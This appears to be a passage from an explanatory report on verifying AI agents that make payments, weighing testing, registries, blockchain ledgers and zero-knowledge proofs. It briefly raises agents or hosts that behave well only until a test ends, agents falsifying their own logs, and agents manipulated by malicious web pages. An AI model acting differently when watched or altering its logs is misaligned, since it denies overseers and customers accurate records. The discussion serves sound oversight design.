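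If an agent handles 60 invoices without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 5%, because an agent that got one in 20 wrong would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The company would need about 3,000 invoices without a mistake to show in the same way that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Testing can therefore reveal a careless agent with fairly few invoices, but not an agent that makes a disastrous payment once a year or a host that behaves well until the test is over.

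### The case for public chains

People who favour public chains mostly object to gatekeepers. In *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, says that under current safeguards the public has to trust either AI companies to contain their own agents or an outside monitor such as METR. Her group wants agents to use tools such as distributed ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs to prove that they have permission for what they do. It also wants agents to be unable to falsify their own logs.

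Roberts, who edits *Fortune*'s crypto coverage, says this may be self-serving, because the group includes many people from the blockchain industry. But the group's advisers include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and the Linux Foundation, which has long hosted open-source projects, hosts the group's first standard.

Visa can drop an agent from its registry, and a host with no other way to reach customers would lose its business, so the worry about gatekeepers is fair. No one controls who enters an open registry. By October 2026 more than 550,000 agents had identities in blockchain-based markets, according to *AgentValve*, one of whose researchers works at the blockchain company Mysten Labs. Visa's nearly 50 partners may each run many agents, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the open markets are easier to join. Agents can also join them without offering anything, as most ERC-8004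 entries show.

A public chain can also make an agent's history portable. If a marketplace closes or expels a host, the host may lose years of good reviews, but ratings on a chain stay readable. Credentials are portable too, but a host can hide the bad ones. A public list of ratings prevents that as long as the host keeps the same identity. A witnessed transparency log could do the same.

### The case against

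Gong, an academic at University College London, sees uses for blockchains in payments and shared records but writes that "Blockchain does not make agents trustworthy." It can't fix a faulty model or detect whether a malicious web page has manipulated an agent. Gong also finds rules on a blockchain rigid, expensive and often too public for institutions. For example, a company that put its list of approved suppliers in a smart contract would reveal it to competitors.

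The objection about cost matters mainly for very small purchases, since hourly anchoring on a cheap chain costs a business next to nothing.

The records' weak connection to legal persons seems the more serious problem because, as Gatta and colleagues observe, even a fully public history may leave nobody to hold accountable. Adding a legal name requires a registrar, bank or other body to check documents, which reintroduces a gatekeeper. An operator may accept this check for a $40,000 payment but prefer to skip it for small ones.

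*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, falls between the two camps. According to the survey, blockchains are most valuable when parties that distrust each other need lasting shared records, automatic coordination or a way to contest payments, while signed logs, ordinary access controls and central systems may be more suitable in other cases.

Sellers on either side have little reason to tell an operator which description fits. Caballero, who works for a foundation that promotes decentralised identity, summarises much of the sales talk at the September conference as "buy my product/trust my middleware".

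Some researchers want to remove the middleman without necessarily using a chain. In November 2026 the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, a British research agency. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a hypothetical case in which a manufacturer's agent asks an unknown supplier about its production, emissions and finances. The supplier's agent would prove its answers from confidential records without revealing them. The centre presents this as a hypothesis to test. It also plans to develop ways to tie the data to their sources. This will be important because a supplier could otherwise give a valid proof about figures it had made up.
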